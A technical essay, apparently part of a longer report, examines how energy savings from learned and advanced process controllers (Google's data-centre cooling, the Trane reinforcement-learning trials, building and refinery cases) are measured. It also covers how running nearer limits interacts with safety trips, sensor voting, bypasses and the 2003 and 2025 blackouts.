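In 2018 Google announced that the AI now controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how much energy different combinations of actions would use. The system picks the combination that would use the least energy while meeting a list of safety constraints, and drops any action it has low confidence in. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen actions against a second list before carrying them out. If the AI breaks a constraint, the plant falls back to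 a neutral state, and operators can return to the old rules at any time.

The improvement in energy used per ton of cooling, compared with past performance, grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the growth to more training data, but a comparison with the past can't separate the effect of more data from other changes in the same months, such as software fixes or equipment repairs.

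Google deliberately confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used. Gamble and Gao accept that this gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability, but they don't say how much. Subtracting 30% from 40% isn't a reliable way to work out the amount, because the two percentages may cover different data centres, periods and baselines.

The narrowed range was also a software limit on a new controller that people didn't yet fully trust. Google planned to widen it as the technology matured. An owner in the same position would lose those savings even in a building with no relays, and could recover them later without removing any hardwired protection.

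*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count this as reinforcement learning because a public primary source would first have to show that the controller wasn't ordinary predictive control. Google and DeepMind researchers have since described its algorithm as reinforcement learning. Either way, the controller's rule for acting came from data.

### Alternating days

Those researchers ran a better test at two commercial sites, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). They worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems. One site was a chiller plant that cools several buildings on a university campus. The other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

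The learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every handover so that one controller's decisions wouldn't affect the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the savings over a typical building's rules would probably be larger.

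This design deals with most of the problems in Google's earlier comparison, but the people who built the controller still did the measuring, and they measured for three months rather than a full year. The *Survey* counts the trials as two live experiments, not as a lasting deployment.

Luo and colleagues gave the controller 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the readings that resulted. It could always obey the first kind. For the second kind it had to predict, so it left itself some room:

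predicted reading + α × σₘ ≤ limit

σₘ is the spread among the predictions of ten neural networks, and the researchers set α to 1. Suppose the water supply must stay at or below 45°F. If the networks predict an average of 44.2°F with a spread of 0.5°F, the sum is 44.7°F and the controller may take the action. If they predict an average of 44.6°F with the same spread, the sum is 45.1°F and the controller must choose another action.

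The formula looks like the one for back-off, but σ now measures how much the networks' predictions differ rather than how much the pressure in the vessel fluctuated. The controller therefore keeps further from a limit in conditions where it has little data. More data should reduce that distance without changing the limit.

The building management system kept its own safety checks and could alter the controller's actions before passing them to the equipment. If the controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or found no action that satisfied all its limits, the old rules took over.

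Sometimes the limits were too strict. The researchers found that Trane's controller did things the learned controller was not allowed to do, and they worked with Trane to relax those limits. This is the clearest case here of people loosening limits to help a learned controller. But the facility managers had drawn up those limits specially for the AI, and relaxing them gave it some of the freedom Trane's controller already had. Luo and colleagues say they couldn't measure how much each adjustment contributed to the savings.

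The savings were largest in cool weather and when demand was low. When the equipment ran close to full capacity, the controller still did better than the old rules but by less, probably because it had fewer choices left. If the gains had depended on pushing equipment to its limits, one might expect them to be largest near full capacity.

Much of the gain came from dividing the work differently between the cooling tower and the chiller. The tower can use more power to make colder water, which lets the chiller use less. Trane's controller held the water temperature at a fixed setting, while the learned controller adjusted it to the conditions and usually set it lower. That saves energy without bringing any equipment closer to a trip.

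The controller also learned to work around bad sensors. In one case the sensors in the chillers read 2°F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. The controller set the chillers to 47°F and got 45°F in the pipe. Like the reactor owners with their new flowmeters, it recovered margin lost to a measurement error. But this worked only if the pipe sensor was the accurate one. If that sensor had been reading 2°F low, the water would have been at 47°F, over the limit. In a chiller plant that error would leave a building warm, but the owner of a pressure vessel would want the trip to have its own sensor.

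### How the measurement changes the answer

Field tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee show how much a learned controller's measured savings depend on the baseline. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (2024) compares three ways of running the heating and cooling in a test building: conventional control, a published set of better fixed rules, and reinforcement learning. Compared with conventional control, the fixed rules cut hourly energy use by 45% and the learned controller cut it by 66%.

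The researchers also used a computer model of the building to estimate savings over a year, which were 42% with the better rules and 54% with the learned controller. If a building used 100 units of energy under conventional control, it would use 58 with the better rules and 46 with the learned controller. The learned controller would therefore use (58 − 46) / 58 = 21% less energy than the rules, which need no learning. For an owner who hasn't yet tried the rules, the 21% is more relevant than the 54%.

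Another error comes from measuring only the part of a building that the new controller runs. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulate a building in Indiana over five cold days, with an advanced controller running a quarter of the floor area. The controller lets that zone cool down, which cuts its heating cost from $10.17 to $8.34. But heat then leaks in from the neighboring area, where the heating cost rises from $30.49 to $31.70. The zone appears to save $1.83, but the building as a whole saves $0.62.

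When energy prices change slowly, the size of the error depends only on the walls:

overstatement / true saving = heat flow through inner walls / heat flow through outer walls

In this building, the inner walls pass 90 watts per degree of temperature difference and the outer walls 45, so the overstatement is about twice the true saving. A room with no outside walls would save nothing, even if its own meter showed a saving. Of the 80 papers on commercial buildings in an earlier review, 46 had tested only part of a building, and none of those accounted for heat flow through the inner walls.

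Industrial plants can have a similar problem. If the column at Yokkaichi takes more waste heat, another unit may get less and need more steam. The saving is real if the heat would otherwise have been wasted, but the published baseline covers only the steam that had kept the column's level steady.

In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on tests in real buildings and judged that 71% used methods that could give unreliable results. In the rest, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, weighted by test length. Only 16 of the 104 papers tested reinforcement learning, so the averages may reflect model predictive control more than reinforcement learning. Just 13 papers reported what the controllers cost to install and run, or discussed the difficulties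 of doing so. Savings of 13% might not cover the cost of installation in a small building.

The US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, has published one of the few recent evaluations by a customer. Its *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026) covers a trial at a Las Vegas courthouse, run with a national laboratory. The software used machine learning to predict peaks in demand but fixed rules to respond to them, so it was only partly a learned controller. It cut the building's total energy use by 4.3% compared with 2021.

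That is lower than the 9% and 13% in the Trane trials, but those were percentages of a chiller plant's energy. If a chiller plant used a third of its building's energy, those savings would be 3% and 4.3% of the building's total. The courthouse was also already efficient.

The courthouse's operators were unhappy with the software. Temperatures drifted too far from comfortable levels, and early in the trial the software set the air pressure in the ducts so low that the rooms felt muggy. Staff had to override it and later asked for it to be switched off permanently. Some of the 4.3% may therefore have come from making the building less comfortable, though GSA doesn't report that share separately. Comfort isn't a safety limit, but a controller saves energy in the same way by exceeding either, and energy readings alone don't show whether it has.

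### What audits have found about older software

Engineers at refineries and chemical plants have argued about this kind of measurement for decades. Before installing advanced process control, an engineer typically estimates its value with something like the back-off formula and a guess at how much steadier the plant will be. This approach assumes that the economic improvement comes from reducing variance, an assumption Zhao spells out in a study of model predictive control.

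Nobody knows at that stage whether the assumption will hold. In *Solomon Associates' advanced process control survey*, the consultant Y. Zak Friedman says that measuring the benefits is important but difficult, and that owners approve projects based on estimates. Hawkins and Hackney (2012), two engineers from the chemical company LyondellBasell, recall in *Advanced Process Control* that many projects went ahead without a formal economic analysis because people generally accepted the benefits. By 2012 companies had begun to ask for real-time measurements of how their controllers performed.

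An audit can also show that an estimate was too low. At Shell's Deer Park site, a controller on one unit kept the diesel's sulphur content closer to the permitted maximum, since removing extra sulphur earns nothing. Yokogawa's *About Shell Deer Park* reports that a study after installation put the savings at nearly three times the original estimate (about 198% above it). Yokogawa helped to install the controller, so this too is a supplier's claim.

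Even a careful audit may not be independent. Trivella, Oglesby and Nogueira (2005) base the benefits they report for their controllers at the Sines refinery in Portugal on what they call rigorous post-audits, but two of them worked for the software's supplier and the third for the refinery. *Advanced Process Controls Across the Hydrocarbon Value Chain*, a paper on Saudi Aramco's own approach, describes universal standards for the economic benchmarking of these controllers as virtually nonexistent, so Aramco has to choose its own method for Fadhili.

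A controller also has to stay switched on. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) describes suppliers who tune a system and leave, and operators who may then return to old habits and disable it within months. Sometimes the operators blame it for an incident it didn't cause. In *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials*, the consultancy McKinsey claims that in some cases fewer than 10% of installed controllers are active or properly optimised.

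Suppose operators of the invented vessel switch its new controller off 40% of the time, and lower the setpoint from 8.75 back to 8.5 bar whenever they do. The yearly gain falls from $100,000 to $60,000. If they forget to lower the setpoint, the old fluctuation of 0.10 bar returns while the pressure is only 0.25 bar below the trip, which is 2.5 standard deviations instead of five. About one reading in 160 would be above 9.0 bar, so the plant would trip almost at once, and the cost of the trip might be missing from the controller's accounts.

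An audit should therefore count the hours when the controller was off as well as those when it was on, and describe the state of whatever the new controller replaced. McKinsey describes a pulp and paper mill where operators distrusted its controllers and ran the mill by hand, and where nobody had ever calibrated some critical sensors. The mill set up its idle controllers, calibrated its instruments and used data analysis to choose better setpoints, which McKinsey says led to $21 million in earnings after 12 weeks. If the mill had bought a learned controller instead, the supplier could have credited much of that gain to AI.

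### Where the savings came from

Any of these savings could have come from the controller regulating the process better, from it cutting some of the extra margin operators kept out of caution, or from someone relaxing a protective limit. The published details are only enough to sort the savings roughly among these explanations.

| Case | Reported saving | Compared with | Likely source | Change to limits |
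|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | About 40% of the steam used to hold the level | Manual control | Better regulation, perhaps less caution | None reported |
| Fadhili gas plant | 10–15% of amine and steam | Earlier use | Probably better regulation | None reported |
| Google data centres | About 30% of energy per ton of cooling | Past performance | Better choice of settings | AI's range narrowed |
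| Campus and mixed-use complex | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | Tuned rules on alternate days | Better choice of settings | Some over-strict software limits relaxed |
| Las Vegas courthouse | 4.3% of the whole building's energy | 2021 | Better scheduling, perhaps less comfort | Comfort slipped |

"Better choice of settings" fits the first explanation only loosely. The back-off formula assumes that a controller makes money by holding a value steady and then moving it towards a limit. A controller that shifts work from a chiller to a cooling tower saves energy without doing either. So the formula can leave out a large part of the gain from a learned controller, and that part does not obviously conflict with a trip.

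Operator caution is hard to identify in these cases, partly because nobody measured it. McKinsey gives a clearer example from a North American smelter. The temperature of the molten slag varied a lot, and if it got too cold the slag could freeze and stop the furnace, so operators kept to overly conservative limits. Engineers recalibrated the sensors, built predictive models from two years of data and used them to improve the controllers. Zinc recovery rose by around 8% by McKinsey's own figures, but McKinsey doesn't say how much of the gain came from better instruments, steadier control or less caution.

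None of the five cases in the table reports relaxing a trip, relief valve or interlock, which suggests that AI can produce savings without weakening a plant's protection. The controllers might have saved more with wider limits, but we can't tell from these studies because none of them ran the same controller with and without a fixed protective limit.

The choice of sites also limits what these results show. ENEOS chose a process that kept its operators busy, and the building trials targeted wasted energy. The trips may not have limited operation at these sites, so their shadow price may have been zero. The results are therefore weak evidence about a compressor or reactor that already runs right up against its trip, where hardwired protection would cost most and an owner would have the strongest reason to want it moved.

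A simulator could supply some of the missing evidence without putting anyone at risk. ENEOS and Aramco both had one for training their controllers. An engineer could run the trained controller with the trip at its present setting, move the simulated trip slightly, retrain the controller, and run it again. The difference in profit would be what the trip costs the plant. The simulator is the weak point because it learns from plant data, and a plant with cautious operators has few readings from close to its limits.

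## Trips that stop a plant without need

A trip takes away some of its owner's operating margin every hour, even if it never acts. The owner loses more when it stops a plant that was in no danger. An owner who wants to loosen or remove a trip will probably point to these shutdowns, so it helps to know how common they are, what each one costs, and whether anyone can recognise them afterwards.

### Three trips at one vessel

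Suppose the hardwired trip on the 10-bar vessel acts three times in a year. In March a wire to its pressure switch breaks while the pressure is steady at 8.5 bar. This is a spurious trip, because the fault is in the protection rather than the process. In June the trip acts at 9.0 bar, but the pressure would have peaked at 9.1 bar and fallen without it. In October the outlet valve jams shut, and the pressure would have passed 10 bar without the trip. Only the October trip prevents harm, so the other two are nuisance trips.

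*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, describes three disconnections within half a minute. One power line disconnected because an instrument measured its voltage wrongly. A transformer in Granada disconnected while the grid's voltage was inside the permitted range. Another line disconnected after the voltage had passed 480 kilovolts (kV), the highest level that generators there must withstand even briefly.

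Engineers don't use the terms consistently or agree on how much a spurious trip matters. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, list "nuisance trip" as another name for a spurious trip. They also count trips caused by false demands as spurious, such as when sunlight sets off a flame detector. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems, classes a spurious trip as a "safe" failure, while OREDA, the oil industry's reliability database, classes it as critical because it stops production.

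Plant records can usually distinguish the March trip from the other two. If the control system has its own transmitter and logged 8.5 bar when the plant tripped, the fault was in the protection. The June and October trips are harder to tell apart. In both logs, the pressure rises to 9.0 bar, the valve closes and the pressure falls, so nobody could see how high the pressure would have gone without the trip.

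To judge whether a trip was needed, an engineer can look for other evidence, such as a jammed valve or an unusually fast pressure rise. A simulator can also estimate how the pressure would have changed without the trip, though less reliably this close to the limit. Hardwired devices make this judgment harder because they record so little. A pressure switch only opens or closes a contact and gives no pressure reading, and a relief valve may open and shut without leaving a record.

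This uncertainty can change whether a trip seems worth its cost. Suppose a plant logs ten trips in ten years, each costing $1 million, and engineers agree that three were spurious. The log doesn't show whether the equipment would have tolerated the other seven excursions. If it would have tolerated them all, the trips cost $10 million and prevented nothing. If one of the seven trips prevented a $20 million explosion, the protection saved twice what its trips cost.

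### How often sensors stop the plant by mistake

Spurious trips are easier to predict than tolerable excursions, because their rate depends mainly on the hardware. Let λ be the number of times a year that one sensor fails in a way that signals a trip. With a single sensor, every such failure stops the plant, so the rate of spurious trips is λ. Many designers add a second sensor and let either one trip the plant, in case the first doesn't respond to a real demand. This arrangement, called one-out-of-two voting, roughly doubles the rate to 2λ, because a failure in either sensor can stop the plant.

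Two-out-of-three voting needs two failures at about the same time. One of the three sensors fails at a rate of 3λ. During the repair time R, the chance that one of the remaining two also fails is about 2λR. Multiplying these gives 6λ²R. Some faults, such as a blocked pipe that feeds all three sensors, affect them together, and if β is the fraction of failures of this kind, the total is

spurious trips a year = 6λ²R + βλ

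Lundteigen and Rausand's full formula also removes the shared faults from the first term, which barely changes the answer.

Take λ = 0.1 a year, a 24-hour repair (0.00274 of a year), 5% shared faults and $1 million a trip.

| Arrangement | Spurious trips a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1 | $100,000 |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.2 | $200,000 |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.005 | $5,000 |

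Nearly all of the $5,000 comes from shared faults. Independent failures account for only about $160 of it, so faster repairs would save almost nothing. Separate pipes for the three sensors might save a few thousand dollars. Voting also does little to prevent trips caused by sunlight if the same sunlight reaches all three flame detectors.

Two-out-of-three voting gives up a little safety in return for fewer needless trips. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of not responding to a real demand. If either of two sensors can trip the plant alone and their faults are independent, both fail to respond 0.01% of the time. With two-out-of-three voting, any two failures block the trip, and there are three possible pairs, so the figure is about 0.03%. If 5% of failures have a shared cause that disables all the sensors at once, the figures become roughly 0.06% and 0.08%, a fairly small difference. Both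 arrangements are much safer than a single sensor.

Lundteigen and Rausand add the rates of needless trips caused by the sensors, the logic and the final devices, such as valves. If the coil that holds the feed valve open burns out once in 50 years, the resulting trips cost $20,000 a year, four times as much as those caused by the three voting sensors.

*A brief discussion over safety costs in new enterprises*, by Esparza and Hochleitner, describes a project whose contractor specified three voting sensors and two shutdown valves for each of 31 safety functions. The calculated rate of spurious trips was still 2.5 a year. Much of that probably came from the valves, since voting sensors should cause few spurious trips and either valve could stop the flow by closing. Despite the extra hardware, eight functions had less protection than they needed, while another eight had more. A redesign that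 simplified the least demanding functions cut the rate to 2 trips a year, which would save $500,000 a year at $1 million a trip.

### Voting with relays

A single mechanical device can't use voting because there is no second reading to compare with its own. If a relief valve's spring weakens, the valve opens early, and no part of it can detect that the pressure was normal. The valve also gives no signal if its disc sticks to the seat. Adding a second relief valve doesn't prevent early opening, because either valve can open alone.

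Relays can vote without software. The owner could fit three pressure switches to the vessel, each of which keeps its own relay (A, B or C) energized while the pressure is normal. Each relay has two contacts that stay closed while it is energized. An electrician wires the contacts in series pairs, A with B, B with C and A with C, and connects the three pairs in parallel in the supply to the feed valve. If relay A drops out, current still flows through B and C and the valve stays open, but if B drops out too, every path is broken and the valve closes.

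A spare contact on each relay can light a lamp when that relay drops out alone, so that a technician knows to repair it. The trip rate stays low only if repairs are quick. If nobody notices the failed channel until a yearly inspection, it will have been out for half a year on average. Then 6λ²R rises to 0.03, and the yearly cost rises from $5,000 to $35,000.

The lamp can't reveal a switch stuck in its normal position, though, because that switch looks the same as a healthy one at normal pressure. Someone has to test the switch to find the fault. A programmable system with transmitters can compare three continuous readings and flag one that has stopped changing. An owner who gives up that software for security reasons has to test the switches more often.

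### What one trip costs

Published estimates of the cost of a trip range from thousands of dollars to millions. Esparza and Hochleitner, who work for the safety consultancy exida, reproduce estimates from a 2008 book that exida published. These include up to $2 million a day for an offshore platform, $1 million a day for a whole refinery, $500,000 for a refinery's catalytic cracker and $35,000 a day for a coker heater. A polystyrene plant loses $20,000 a day but takes 20 days to recover, for a total of $400,000. The estimate for an ethylene plant is $1 million, including the cost of getting the product back to specification. Since exida sells advice on avoiding such losses, an owner should check these figures against the plant's own accounts.

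Ansari, Moonis and Sheikh (2021), in *Applying Process Safety Experiences and Lessons Learnt to Achieve Improvements*, give a far lower number for a made-up oil facility that produces 5,000 barrels a day. In their example, a level transmitter gives a false high reading once in ten years and shuts the facility down for three hours. Much of that time is spent on the restart, because workers have to reset nine shutdown valves in the field, at ten minutes each, and then restart the compressor and pumps.

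At $60 a barrel, three hours of production is worth $37,500. But the owner can sell the oil left in the ground later, so Ansari and colleagues count only 25% or 75% of its value as lost. A trip then costs about $9,400 or $28,100, which works out to $938 or $2,813 a year. They put the price of extra transmitters with two-out-of-three voting at $8,000, or $800 a year over ten years, and recommend buying them in both cases.

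The lower case is weaker than they suggest. It leaves $138 a year to maintain the additional transmitters, a cost they exclude, and one visit by a technician could use that up. They also accept any measure that costs less than twice what it saves, so an owner following their rule could knowingly lose money. The designers of a Norwegian offshore installation, by contrast, chose a single sensor for each trip on their oil and gas separators, partly because of how the investment, operating and maintenance costs of extra sensors compared with the additional oil over the installation's lifetime.

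The value of voting depends on the cost of a trip. In the earlier example, replacing one sensor with three voting sensors avoids about 0.095 trips a year. That is worth $95,000 a year if a trip costs $1 million, but less than $1,000 if it costs $9,400.

### Restarts and bypasses

Measuring a spurious trip only by lost production leaves out the danger of restarting. Pressures, temperatures and flows all change during a restart, and operators do many things by hand that the control system normally does. Lundteigen and Rausand list the higher risk of accidents during start-up among the harms of spurious trips, along with the stress on equipment as it stops and starts. A spurious trip can also cause a hazard directly. If a false signal closes the shutdown valve on the outlet of an oil and gas separator, the pressure in the separator rises and the next layer of protection has to act.

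A second sensor can make a plant less safe, because it adds spurious trips and each restart carries some risk of an accident. Suppose the pressure in a vessel becomes dangerous once a century, and its pressure switch has a 1% chance of not responding. The plant then fails to trip when it should about once in 10,000 years. A second switch that can also trip the plant makes such failures far rarer, but it adds 0.1 spurious trips a year, or ten restarts a century. If more than about one restart in 1,000 leads to an equally bad accident, the second switch causes more accidents than it prevents. Two-out-of-three voting avoids most of the extra restarts.

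Lundteigen and Rausand point out that frequent false alarms also make people lose confidence in the protection. A technician can disable a hardwired trip by putting a short piece of wire across a contact, and operators who have restarted a plant twice in a month because of a faulty switch have a reason to ask a technician to do this. Counts of these bypasses would be hard to trust, because someone who bypasses a trip without permission has little reason to record it.

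The effect on safety is easier to work out. If p is the trip's probability of failure on demand and f is the fraction of the time that it is bypassed, then

effective probability of failure = f + (1 − f) × p

If staff bypass a trip with p = 0.1 for one month a year, its effective probability rises to 0.175, not quite double. For a trip with p = 0.01, the same bypass raises it to 0.093, more than nine times as high. An owner who pays for a very reliable trip and then allows a long bypass has wasted most of the money. If staff bypass the trip when the plant is running badly, as seems likely, demands will also be more common in that month than in the other eleven.

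### When a needless trip spreads through the grid

The plant's owner bears most of these costs. At a power station or on a power line, a needless trip can also cut off electricity to people who don't own or operate the equipment.

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 reached its turning point at 16:05:57, when the Sammis–Star line in Ohio tripped. NERC's technical analysis, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, found that failures then began to spread beyond northeastern Ohio and would have been difficult or impossible to stop with the protection and controls installed at the time. The line's relay had responded to a combination of heavy current and low voltage. These conditions were abnormal, but the line had no short circuit to clear.

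It is unclear, even with detailed records, whether the later trips did more harm than good. The Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20* quotes Jack Casazza, a transmission expert, who thought the Midwest might have kept its power if the equipment had tolerated more disruption. But he also thought the blackout might have spread further, perhaps to the whole East Coast, if the relays hadn't tripped. An investigator in the same article said that plotting two or three seconds of events took weeks. Few plants would put that much work into deciding whether one trip was necessary.

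The Iberian blackout of April 2025 is a clearer case of protection acting inside permitted conditions. It cut off 55 million people in Spain, Portugal and a small part of France, according to Bialek (2026). The problem was high voltage. Many generators help keep voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. When such a generator disconnects, the voltage rises for all the others.

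At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, a transformer in Granada disconnected while carrying 355 megawatts. Red Eléctrica says the grid voltage there was below 418 kV, within the permitted maximum of 435 kV, and calls the disconnection incorrect. The voltage then rose to 424 kV. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) reports that 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz about 19 seconds after the Granada disconnection, and that another 928 megawatts disconnected in several provinces within the next second or so. By 12:33:24 the Spanish system had collapsed. Power took up to 12 hours to return in Portugal and up to 16 hours in parts of Spain.

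Red Eléctrica has an interest in this account because it was responsible for running the grid, and it blames the generators in its report. But it concedes that the voltage may have been too high on the generators' side of the Granada transformer. The transformer's tap changer, which adjusts the ratio between its two voltages, may not have adjusted quickly enough as the grid's voltage rose. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, also describes fast changes on the 400 kV grid that led to overvoltage on the 220 kV side and set off protection there. The Granada relay may therefore have measured a real overvoltage, even though the voltage at the connection to the grid was within the permitted range.

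The European panel's account is more credible, since engineers from two unaffected grid operators led the panel. It found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or didn't suit the system's needs. Citing the final report, Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* says some generators had thresholds below the voltage they were supposed to withstand, and some disconnected instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. The trade publication Digital Substation reports at least ten trips that broke the requirements.

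These trips were one of several causes. Conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Operators had to switch other voltage-lowering equipment by hand, so only about 58% of that equipment's capacity was connected at 12:32. The panel found in simulations that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This doesn't show that correct relay settings alone would have prevented it.

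Spain had also left very little room between the grid's normal operating voltages and those at which generators could disconnect. The grid was allowed to run at up to 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The panel wants Spain to keep to the European range, which ends at 420 kV. This is the same remedy as lowering the setpoint on a pressure vessel, and it would reduce the grid operator's range by 15 kV.

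If a generator's relay acts too late, the owner may lose a transformer; if it acts too early, the owner loses some sales, but other people may lose their electricity. Red Eléctrica says that the voltages in the grid rules are the minimum a generator must withstand, and that owners should set relays higher, typically by more than 2%, and add a delay. For a generator that has to withstand 440 kV, that means a setting of at least 449 kV.

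Many protective relays now run software, so the Iberian trips aren't evidence against hardwired devices in particular. But a mechanical relay with the same low setting and no delay would have disconnected the same plants, and someone would have to visit each site to correct the setting.

Shortly after 11:00 that morning, transformers that supply the railway disconnected at two substations in Zaragoza, although the grid's voltage was within range. Red Eléctrica now regards these disconnections as a prelude to the blackout at 12:33. The panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected generator trip during normal running. They could then find a bad setting from a trip that did no harm.

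### Ways to have fewer trips

Owners can reduce nuisance trips without removing the protection, but each method has a drawback. Petronas, the Malaysian oil company, found that one-out-of-two voting made a new refinery stop too often. Control Global's *Safety excellence cuts costs, boosts profits at Petronas*, a report from a safety-system supplier's 2018 conference, describes two remedies.

An automatic override lasting up to an hour can keep the plant running when one of a pair of transmitters reports a fault, while a technician deals with it. Sharul Rashid, an engineer at Petronas, valued this at $10,000 for each of 100 loops, although the report doesn't give a period. If each transmitter has an average of 0.1 faults a year, a pair would have one every five years, and the plant would spend an average of at most 12 minutes a year on a single transmitter. This reduces safety only slightly,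 as long as the override ends after an hour. If software controls the override, an intruder might be able to fake the fault or extend the time. A timer relay could enforce the one-hour limit.

The other remedy is to add a third transmitter and use two-out-of-three voting. Where wiring in a new one would be too expensive, Petronas may borrow the transmitter that the control system already uses. This reduces spurious trips, but an intruder may be able to falsify the borrowed transmitter's reading. If the intruder keeps that reading normal, both of the other transmitters must respond before the plant trips. If each has a 1% chance of failing to respond, the trip fails about 2% of the time. The original pair, either of which could trip the plant alone, would have failed only 0.01% of the time if their faults were independent.

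Sometimes an owner can replace a trip with an alarm. Ansari and colleagues give the example of a low-level trip that stops high-pressure gas from escaping into the next vessel. If the second vessel can withstand the first one's maximum operating pressure, they see no loss of safety in using an alarm instead. In their facility both pressures are 20 bar, so this works only if the first vessel is not above its normal range when the liquid runs out. The first vessel can exceed 20 bar because its relief valve doesn't open until 27, and the second vessel's relief valve, set at 20, would then have to relieve the gas.

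A time delay can prevent trips during tolerable excursions. Voting can't prevent these trips because all the sensors are reading correctly. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) describes a high-temperature trip on a steam system at a British refinery. Simulation showed that a delayed trip with two setpoints would give the control system time to correct less severe failures without endangering the pipework. Any delay has to fit within the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the accident it would cause if the trip didn't act.

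On the 10-bar vessel, the owner might set the trip to act if the pressure stays above 9.0 bar for 15 seconds, or at once if it reaches 9.5. Suppose the feed valve takes two seconds to close. If the pressure rises slowly from 9.0 bar, by 0.01 bar a second, it reaches only 9.15 bar in 15 seconds, and the control loop may already have reversed the rise by then. If it rises by 0.05 bar a second, it reaches 9.5 bar after 10 seconds and the valve is shut at 9.6 bar, just below the 9.7 at which the relief valve might open. Without the second setpoint, the pressure would have reached 9.85 bar before the valve shut.

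A timer relay and a second pressure switch can do all this without software. But the delay uses the margin between the trip and the relief valve, which an owner may already have used to get more output. If the owner has raised the trip to 9.5 bar to allow a higher setpoint, pressure rising at 0.05 bar a second reaches 9.7 bar four seconds after it passes the trip. The valve takes two seconds to close, so the delay can be at most two seconds, which is probably too short for the control loop to correct anything.

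## How running nearer the limit adds to the work of protection

An owner who raises a setpoint leaves the trip as it was, but the trip then has to act more often. Safety engineers put the effect on risk in one line:

accident frequency = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

Suppose something drives the invented vessel's pressure dangerously high once in ten years, as the jammed outlet valve did, and the trip's probability of failure on demand is 0.005. Leaving the relief valve aside, the vessel would have an accident once in 2,000 years. If a new optimiser doubles the number of such events, the vessel would have an accident once in 1,000 years, even though the trip is unchanged. To restore the old risk, the owner would need a trip with half the probability of failure on demand, 0.0025.

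Engineers usually estimate the demand rate when they design a plant, so the estimate may be years old when the owner adds a learned controller. Wright and colleagues found that guidance on hazard analysis often concentrates on early reviews, to keep costs down, and gives less attention to operation and maintenance. But the first edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires owners to check the demand rate in actual operation against the one they assumed in the risk assessment (IEC, 2003). An owner who installs an optimiser has a good reason to repeat that check.

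### Counting the demands

The share of readings above a limit doesn't show how often a trip will act, because ten high readings in a row are only one demand. Rice's formula, which the American engineer Stephen Rice worked out in the 1940s while studying electrical noise, counts the separate occasions:

crossings per year = N × exp(−k²/2)

N is the number of times a year the pressure rises through its mean, and k is the distance from the mean to the limit in standard deviations. The formula applies to a Gaussian signal, whose values follow the normal distribution, and assumes the pattern of fluctuation stays the same all year.

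The number of times the pressure rises through a given level depends on how often it is near that level and how fast it is moving there. In a Gaussian signal, the speed has the same distribution at every level, so the number of crossings differs between levels only because the pressure is near some more often than others. This follows the normal curve, so the pressure crosses a level k standard deviations from the mean exp(−k²/2) times as often as it crosses the mean.

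The better controller has halved the vessel's σ to 0.05 bar. If the pressure rises through its mean ten times an hour, N is 87,600 a year. At a setpoint of 8.75 bar, which is 5σ below the trip at 9.0 bar, the pressure reaches the trip about once in three years. At 8.80 bar, or 4σ below, it does so about 29 times a year. Raising the setpoint by this last 0.05 bar earns the owner an extra $20,000 a year and makes the trip act 90 times as often.

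Most of those 29 would be nuisance trips. A Gaussian signal that crosses a high limit typically rises only about σ/k further, here roughly 0.01 bar, and then turns back. The vessel's design pressure is 1 bar above the trip, so multiplying 29 by 0.005 would greatly exaggerate the number of accidents. On a machine whose damage starts right at the limit, though, that calculation would have to include every crossing.

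Running at a higher pressure endangers the vessel mainly by making large upsets worse. If a failure somewhere in the plant raises the pressure by 1.3 bar, the vessel peaks at 9.8 bar from a setpoint of 8.5 bar, but at 10.1 bar from a setpoint of 8.8 bar. The higher setpoint therefore makes a trip necessary for an upset that the vessel could previously have tolerated without one.

### More than one demand a year

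In IEC's first edition, a safety function in demand mode acts only when process conditions require it, so a fault in it does no harm unless the process or its control system also fails. In continuous mode, a fault in the safety function can cause an accident by itself. IEC advises engineers to apply the continuous-mode criteria in most cases where demands come more than once a year. Engineers call operation below that rate low-demand and operation above it high-demand.

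An example shows the reason for the line. Suppose a technician tests the vessel's trip once a year, and the trip develops a hidden fault once a century. The fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the probability of failure is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If demands are years apart, the technician will usually find the fault before the next one. With 29 demands a year, the next one comes after about 12 days, so nearly every hidden fault meets a demand before anyone finds it.

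The trip therefore fails in service about once a century at 8.80 bar, compared with once in 600 years at 8.75. The low-demand formula would overstate the rate as 29 × 0.005 failures a year, or one in seven years, because the trip can't fail in service more often than it breaks. IEC also notes in its definitions that the hazard rate won't be higher than the rate of dangerous failures.

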